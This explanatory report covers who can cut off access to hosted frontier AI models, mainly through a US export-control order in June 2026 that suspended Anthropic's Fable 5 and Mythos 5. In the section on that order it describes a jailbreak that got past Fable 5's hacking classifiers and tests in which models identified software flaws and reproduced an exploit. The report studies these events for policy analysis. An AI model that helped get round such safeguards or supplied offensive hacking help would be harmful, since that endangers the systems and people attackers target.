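# Who can withdraw access to a hosted frontier AI model: national, bilateral and multilateral arrangements

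## Who can cut off a hosted AI model

A hosted AI model runs on computers operated by its developer or a cloud company, and people use it over a network. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are hosted, as are most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Users avoid the cost of the hardware but have no copy of the model, so their access depends on several other parties continuing to provide it.

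Some of those parties are companies and some are governments, often in different countries. Their power to end access drew wide attention in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order led the developer Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. "Withdrawal of access" here means any ending of access, whether for one user, one country or everyone. A suspension is a withdrawal that is meant to be temporary or that someone can reverse.

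### From a user's request to the weights

A hypothetical hospital in Nairobi uses a model from a Californian developer to summarise patients' records. It buys access through the platform of an American cloud company, which runs the model in a data centre near Cape Town. The hospital has no contract with the developer. When a doctor asks for a summary, the hospital's software sends the record to the platform's API (application programming interface, which takes requests from other programs), along with a key that identifies the hospital's account. The platform checks the key and passes the text to machines in the data centre. These machines hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and use them to compute a summary, which they send back to Nairobi as text.

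The weights stay on the host's servers throughout. The hospital receives answers but nothing that would let it generate the next one itself, and somebody can stop its request at each stage.

| Where the request stops | Who can stop it | Usual legal means | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The company that issued the key | Terms of service | One customer |
| Country | The developer | Terms of service | Every customer in that country |
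| Cloud platform | The cloud company or the developer | The contract between them | All who buy the model through that platform |
| Model | The developer, by choice or on its home state's order | Terms of service; export control | Some or all users, on every platform |
| Data centre | The host state, or the state whose export rules follow the chips | Territorial law; export control | Users whose requests run there |

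The hospital can protect itself against some of these failures by paying for a second cloud account with a data centre in another country, but this doesn't help if the problem is with the model itself. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June, firms using the affected models through the big cloud platforms all lost access at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier, not on the platforms or their customers.

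A cut-off can also be partial. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) describes a safety feature in one of those models, Fable 5, that sent some high-risk sessions to a less capable model. A developer could in principle do the same to a whole group of customers. The hospital would still receive summaries, but they might be worse, and the hospital might not notice the change for some time.

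No row of the table applies if the hospital has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and runs it on its own machines. The developer may stop publishing new versions, a website may take the files down and Kenya may forbid their use, but nobody abroad can disable the hospital's copy by closing an account. If the hospital runs the same weights on rented machines, the cloud company and the host state can still cut off access.

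Independence of this kind needs hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters; at one byte for each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. A hospital would more likely run something far smaller and weaker. Even Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models in a joint British and American government test of hacking skill that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss: on a simulated company network with 32 steps to complete, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. (The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen that performance either.)

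In a 2026 essay on the position of Central Asian institutions, the Substack writer Okhodjaev distinguishes using Chinese open weights from using Chinese-hosted services, which commentators often conflate. No one in Beijing can cut off a user's access to the weights, but the user still relies on a foreign company for updates and cannot independently verify what that company optimised the model for.

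### Four actors and their legal means

The developer can cut off access under its terms of service, which every customer accepts and few negotiate. OpenAI, for example, publishes a list of supported countries and warns that it may suspend accounts used from anywhere else. Russia and Belarus are not on the list. Okhodjaev notes that when the company tightened enforcement in mid-2024 against traffic from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, it was acting against users in places it had never agreed to serve, and it removed no country from the list. Sanctions and export law influence such terms, but the developer can change them without a government order.

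A cloud company that hosts a model has one contract with the developer and another with the customer, and the service stops if either ends. Some cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign customers about government orders to suspend service. Microsoft has told Europeans that it would challenge any such order in court, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. That promise alone does not guarantee that the service would continue while the court considered the case.

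The home state is the state whose law binds the developer, which in the invented case is the United States. It can act on the company wherever the users are, and so far it has used export control to do so. It may not always need a legal instrument. According to Okhodjaev, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks in late June 2026 after two White House offices asked it to. No law compelled the company, and the voluntary review framework that a presidential order had called for earlier that month did not yet exist.

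The host state, where the data centre is located, has a government's ordinary powers over its own territory. Its courts and regulators can give orders to the data centre's operator even if the parent company is foreign. These orders can conflict with the home state's. Under § 734.12 of the US export rules, complying with either those rules or foreign law does not excuse a company from the other. The company that runs the Cape Town data centre could therefore receive a US order to stop serving the hospital and a South African order to continue, and § 734.12 would not excuse it from either. The developer would probably follow the US order, because its staff and most of its assets are in the United States.

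### Export control in plain words

Export control laws require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge can pass to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most items with both civilian and military uses. *Part 734* of the regulations sets out their scope.

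A sender needs a licence only when three conditions are met. First, the item must be subject to the regulations, which cover everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, with exceptions that include published information and software. Second, someone must export the item (send it out of the United States), re-export it (send it from one foreign country to another) or transfer it in-country (change its user or use within one foreign country). Third, another part of the regulations must require a licence for that item, destination, user or purpose.

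Licence requirements usually appear in a public list, but BIS can also impose one on a single company through an is-informed letter, which names the exports that now need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

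Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Kenyan engineer on a work visa opens controlled source code in the developer's Californian office, the developer has exported it to Kenya. A Kenyan colleague with US permanent residency can read the same file without an export taking place, because the rule excludes permanent residents and naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

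Copying the weights to Cape Town was plainly an export, whether or not it needed a licence. The hospital's query and the model's answer are much harder to classify as one. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that a control might cover. The weights fit the regulations most clearly, but if the developer serves the model from its own machines, a control on weights would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. A control might instead cover particular answers, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. The broadest control would cover any use of the running model, and it has the weakest legal basis.

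Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases the objection on the meaning of "release". Releasing technology means revealing it, and a user who types a prompt does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government would probably reply that access does give away what the model can do, because of distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every prompt one. This seems the better reading of the current text. However, a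 company that receives an is-informed letter has to decide within hours, well before arguments about the word "release" can be settled.

Congress has acted as though existing law does not give BIS power over remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS power over remote access as well as exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that for nearly twenty years cloud companies had based their compliance on the understanding that selling computing power is not exporting. The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

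That same week, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which covers data centres anywhere in the world, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre now needs a licence to give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. The rule applies even to chips already installed. Operators who already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the requirement also covers the use of remote computing to train or supply models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)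 quotes the bureau's earlier guidance that a seller of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", and treats the new rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority.

This rule is not aimed at anything like the Nairobi hospital. But if the chips in the Cape Town data centre that serves the hospital fall under the American rules, the US government has some control over what the centre's operator does with them, as well as over the developer.

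The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but a clause on model weights remained in the published regulations in August 2026. Even the Diffusion Rule did not control the published weights of open models, according to a contemporary Mondaq article, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

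### Where the developers and the computers are

Any state can be a home state in theory, but in practice the two that matter are the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, write that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models. Okhodjaev cites a Federal Reserve assessment that puts the United States at about 74 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity, China at 14 per cent and the European Union at under 5 per cent.

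These numbers are uncertain. The dataset behind the Federal Reserve's shares covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and a single country's share could be off by several percentage points. A ranking of models depends on who ranks them. "Control" of computing power can mean ownership or location, so an American company's data centre in South Africa could count towards either country. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a global census that counted the chips available in public clouds by location. The census divided the world into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run existing models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Such a census will tend to miss the private clusters of the large developers. Still, errors of a few points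 would not change the order of the countries, and under each way of counting most states are dependent states, whose governments and firms rely on frontier models they neither develop nor control.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the think tank concluded that states which build their own data centres to escape American clouds mostly shift their exposure to another layer of American technology. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in its index had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. In the hospital example, Kenya could become the host state, but the United States would still be the home state.

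### Six questions for every case

RUSI asks who sets the tiers in tiered access to AI models, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have. Comparing cut-offs requires a few more questions.

- Who may start a cut-off? It may be a company's compliance team, a minister, a court or one member of a group of states.
- Who must agree before it takes effect? Often nobody. A duty to consult does not count as agreement, since the party consulted cannot prevent anything.
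- Whom does it cover? The boundary may follow accounts, nationality, territory or the model itself, and there may be exemptions for trusted partners, meaning organisations or states that keep their access while others lose it.
- How much notice do users get? Some hold a continuity guarantee, a promise of notice, consultation, exemption or remedy if access is to end. Most hold nothing of the kind.
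- Who can appeal, and to whom? The hospital is not a party to an order that a government addresses to a developer, so a right of appeal for the developer may be of little use to it.
- Who restores access? A government may lift its order, but the developer still has to switch the model back on, and it may do so on new terms.

Arrangements differ most on the second question. In a co-signed exit, access or an arrangement ends only when two or more named parties have approved. The signatories may be two governments, a government and a company, or two officials of the same state, and the protection varies greatly with who they are. A second signature from within the home state guards against a rash official, but it does not protect a foreign hospital if the whole government agrees to cut it off. It also matters whether the second signature is a legal requirement or a technical one. If the developer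 can disable the model alone, Kenya can enforce a rule requiring its consent only afterwards, if at all. In either form, a co-signed exit takes time, and there may be little of it if the model is dangerous.

Withdrawal of access is also different from treaty exit, which is a state's departure from an international agreement. The hospital can lose its model while every treaty between Kenya and the United States remains in force, and a state can leave an AI agreement while its citizens keep using the same models under the same commercial contracts. A single treaty might even set very different rules for the two, requiring a year's notice from a member that wants to leave but allowing that member to cut off a foreign hospital within hours.

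## One government acting alone: the US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign users. He needed no one else's signature. Within five hours Anthropic had switched off both models for all users, including Americans, and most users did not get them back until July.

### Four days in June

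Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for helping defenders find flaws in important software before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic relied partly on classifiers to stop people from using it for hacking. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

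A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round such safeguards. Amazon's researchers found one for Fable 5 within days and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted hacking could harm the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking skills of every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

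Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the matter.

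On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Reports agree on a 90-minute deadline but differ on what it was for. Herrera and Nolan place it before the letter, while according to a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the export controls. The passages that news agencies quoted from the letter contain no deadline, and Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, so the deadline was probably set in the conversations before the letter.

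The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "[u]ntil further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The sentence appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Formally, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement, but Anthropic told its customers that the government had ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The company had no licence that evening, so the requirement had the same effect as a suspension order.

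The quoted text did not bar Americans from using the models. But the requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had turned the models off for Americans and foreigners alike. It also had to deny access to its own foreign employees, some of whom, Rozenshtein pointed out, might be needed to repair the fault.

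Lutnick may have wanted the wider shutdown. According to *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, a reporter's post that survives in an aggregator's copy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him on the Friday that the company could no longer make the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The sourcing is thin, but if the exchange took place, the secretary was asking for more in conversation than he had put in writing.

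### The government's reasons

The letter gave a legal ground and very little else. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick wrote of a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. This is the risk named in the regulation. He did not explain what such users could do with these models that they could not do already.

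Officials gave fuller reasons elsewhere. David Sacks, who had been White House AI czar and still advised the administration, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the administration used export control as a last resort.

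An unnamed official gave a different kind of reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. Repairing Fable 5 would not have met this concern, because the aim was to give defenders time. If a new model can find weaknesses faster than agencies can patch them, a short delay is useful even when the model's safeguards are good. But the same reasoning would justify delaying any model of comparable skill, whoever made it.

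Mistrust had also built up before the launch. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive an earlier version of Mythos. The company then added about 50 more. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan relay, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other press accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the same reporting, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 even went on sale. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered a measure that part of the government already wanted.

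Sources disagree about what happened between the administration and Anthropic before 12 June. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to deploy. A source told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning before Friday that anyone considered the export of Fable a threat to national security. Different agencies may have told Anthropic different things, and because there was no formal approval procedure, "approval" could mean little more than that a testing team had raised no objection.

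### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic first objected to the evidence. On 12 June it said that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a report that it believed prompted the order. It said the flaws the report described were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

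Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results hold, the order did not keep foreign intelligence services from doing these tasks, because they could use Kimi K2.7 instead.

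The company also explained why a successful jailbreak is not necessarily dangerous. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user who bypasses only the outer part of that margin gets help with routine defensive work. A "universal" jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far worse, and Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5. It doubted that any developer could make a model immune to every narrow bypass, and argued that recalling a model over one would halt new releases across the industry.

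These are a company's tests of its own product, and they prove less than Anthropic suggests. A weak model's ability to repeat one demonstration does not prove that the same technique would have failed on harder targets. But the public has only officials' descriptions of the danger. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had examined both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's account, but Kessler named CAISI as the source of the government's assessment when the House committee asked him, so CAISI's view of the original safeguards matters a good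 deal. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason for a worldwide cut-off, and the wish to gain time looks like a better one.

Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models. The company wanted a statutory process with published standards, and it said this order did not follow one.

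Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Two weeks later, however, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its launch, which suggests that its concern went beyond one company. Anthropic had instead faced a threat of prosecution after its model launched.

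### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently build.

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026). Quartz (2026) put the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5.

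Because the exemption covered whole organisations, Anthropic did not have to check the nationality of their employees. A German engineer at an exempted American company, for example, could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the beneficiaries as US organisations, so the foreign members of Glasswing, some of whom had been using Mythos to protect their own systems, stayed cut off. On 5 June President Trump had signed a memorandum requiring US security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order made Anthropic cut off allied governments, which the memorandum forbids any vendor to do to the US government.

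The controls on both models ended on Tuesday 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. This fell well short of guardrails nobody could bypass, and the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence after it agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes early government access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this resembles the cooperation that a presidential order four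 weeks earlier had invited developers to offer voluntarily, but Anthropic made its commitments while two of its products were under export control.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. The big cloud platforms were to follow "as quickly as possible", so a customer like the Nairobi hospital, which buys through one of them, could expect to wait longer. Although the licence requirement had gone, the wider return of Mythos 5 to foreign partners still depended on further coordination with the government.

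### The legal basis, step by step

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations. It allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

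The same section of the act also provides for consultation between agencies and for public notice when the government identifies such a technology. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what basis it claimed for bypassing it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The department could answer that an interim control exists to cover the time such a process takes, but that answer would be stronger if it had also started the process.

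The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to inform a person that certain exports need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order also applied to Canadians and Germans, whose countries are not covered by the provision. The government's best defence is probably that a Chinese officer can open an account through a front company in Toronto, and that Anthropic had just admitted it could not tell who its users were. In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the finding of risk some basis in fact, but knows of no precedent for extending such a finding to every foreigner, regardless of country or use.

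The is-informed letter applied these powers to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters normally concern a company's dealings with specific parties in China, and that a public rule often follows. The June letter was new only in its breadth. BIS can also issue such letters quickly. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler told Congress that BIS did not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter, and that there had been no interagency review of this one.

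BIS could have put the models on its public control list instead, but the list had no suitable entry. The AI Diffusion Rule would have added one for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. In June 2026 the same administration imposed a far wider control by private letter. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS define the capabilities that worry it and publish a temporary listing in a holding category, so that every developer would know where the threshold lies.

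### Whether a prompt is an export

Even after a valid finding of risk, BIS can control only exports, re-exports and transfers. Lutnick's letter covered sending or taking the models out of the country and releasing them to foreigners inside it. Someone using Fable 5 from Paris does neither in any ordinary sense.

BIS has taken this view too. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also supports this view.

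Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, is the most sympathetic to the government among these lawyers. He found a "facially plausible" legal framework for the order. He thought the model's weights fit it best, but a control on them would not reach customers. To reach customers, the government could use his more tentative argument that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, since customers do receive the answers. On this theory, if the filters cannot reliably block the dangerous answers, the government must ban all foreign use as a precaution. The order's legality then depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

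Harvard Law Review had the text of the letter and found that it did not fit this theory. Lutnick named the two models as the controlled items, but did not refer to particular answers or identify any controlled item that those answers would help to build. The answers he was presumably worried about did not exist yet, so at most he was controlling the kind of potential access that BIS does not count as a release. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading, aimed at the models' offensive output, which would fit Rozenshtein's theory better. Lutnick could have written a letter limited to that output, but it would have left most foreign users connected.

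The word "models" in the regulations' definition of technology supports the government's case less than it seems to. According to Mayer Brown, the word has been there since at least 1996, when it can't have meant frontier AI models.

Some of the arguments against the government are weak too. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public, and the Harvard Law Review considers this exemption a plausible argument for Anthropic. But the company would have to argue that it had made Fable 5 widely available while also arguing that a user who types a prompt never receives it. It could plead the two in the alternative, but it would be hard to argue both with equal conviction.

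Sanctions law would have been no easier for the government to use. The Treasury already forbids supplying some cloud-based services to Russia, so it has less trouble treating a service as something it can control. But the main sanctions statute protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems, because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

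The order was legally strongest against a foreign employee with direct access to the weights and weakest against ordinary foreign customers, who were the reason it mattered. But to test whether it held against those customers, Anthropic would have had to keep serving them, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

### Review and appeal

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic was to use the department's ordinary online portal and that the requirement would last until BIS changed or ended it by another letter. BIS would therefore decide when to end its own control, and the quoted parts of the letter give no criteria for that decision. The four House members asked Lutnick what his criteria and timetable were and who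 in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

One department could cut off access on its own, but State, Defense and Energy would also have reviewed a licence application to restore it. Lutnick bypassed that process too, ending the licence requirement by letter after private talks.

Anthropic did not take the order to court. It had practical reasons to negotiate, because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, it was already fighting the Pentagon's designation, and both sides said they wanted a quick settlement. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US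 to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that a model and its answers count as protected informational materials. The controls ended a week later, so an injunction would have had little effect.

Legion at least had an American company's standing and a contract for the model. The Nairobi hospital has neither, and would probably have found it harder to get an American court to hear its case. Nobody in the process had a duty to notify the hospital, consult it or consider what it would lose.

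### Control by request

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

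Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios, Sacks secured this position because he feared licensing would entrench the largest developers.

The disclaimer only prevents section 3 from becoming the source of a licensing power. Section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that other laws give each department, so Lutnick's letter was compatible with the text of the order, although for two models it created the kind of requirement that the president had just disclaimed. Section 5(c) adds that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer that volunteers a model for 30 days cannot go to court if officials ask for 60.

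The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Kessler addressed that problem the same month, telling Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first test of how this would work. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the launch to a small set of partners. It called this the first time the government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter exempting Mythos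 5, it presented the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and opened them to what it called a small group of trusted partners. Breached.company (2026), a trade site, put the number at roughly 20.

It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which sounds as if it only notified the government. But TechSpot (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. By that account, a customer needed approval from both the company and the government. No public document set out who could have the model or why.

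Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed its position was voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability, but voiced reservations about making government previews a requirement. The general release followed about two weeks later. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it made its decision while Fable 5 was still offline, when refusing would have carried an obvious risk.

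A delayed launch is easier on users than a withdrawal. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet, and the previous model remained available. But users had even less to challenge than Anthropic's customers did. Legion could ask a judge to vacate a letter, while a company that was not one of OpenAI's early partners had only the news that the White House had made a request.

### The rules at the end of 2026

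In July Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models. The bureau's November rule covers remote access to chips and does not require a licence for ordinary use of a finished model. But the bureau did claim the power to control remote access in a published regulation, which makes the theory behind the June letter look less isolated. Power over the use of chips would not by itself establish power over the use of a model.

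BIS lifted the controls on Anthropic without giving up any of the powers it had claimed. Under its reading of the law, it could send another developer a similar letter without a new statute, a published standard or another department's consent. The Remote Access Security Act, if enacted, would give that authority a firmer legal basis.

The next letter might cut off only foreigners. In June, Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American businesses lost the models too and had their own reasons to want them back. After the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the Mondaq article on the 90-minute deadline. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider similar controls. A developer with such controls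 could comply without cutting off Americans, which would leave foreigners with fewer allies in Washington.

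## A developer and its military customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" three months before the Commerce Department cut off the company's foreign users, partly because officials feared that Anthropic might end American soldiers' access to its models. The dispute began over two conditions in a contract. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, and the military may still exclude Anthropic's models from its contracts.

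### The contract and its two conditions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, a list of things that customers promise not to do with a model. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

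The military version of the policy was looser than the commercial one and even allowed offensive hacking. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

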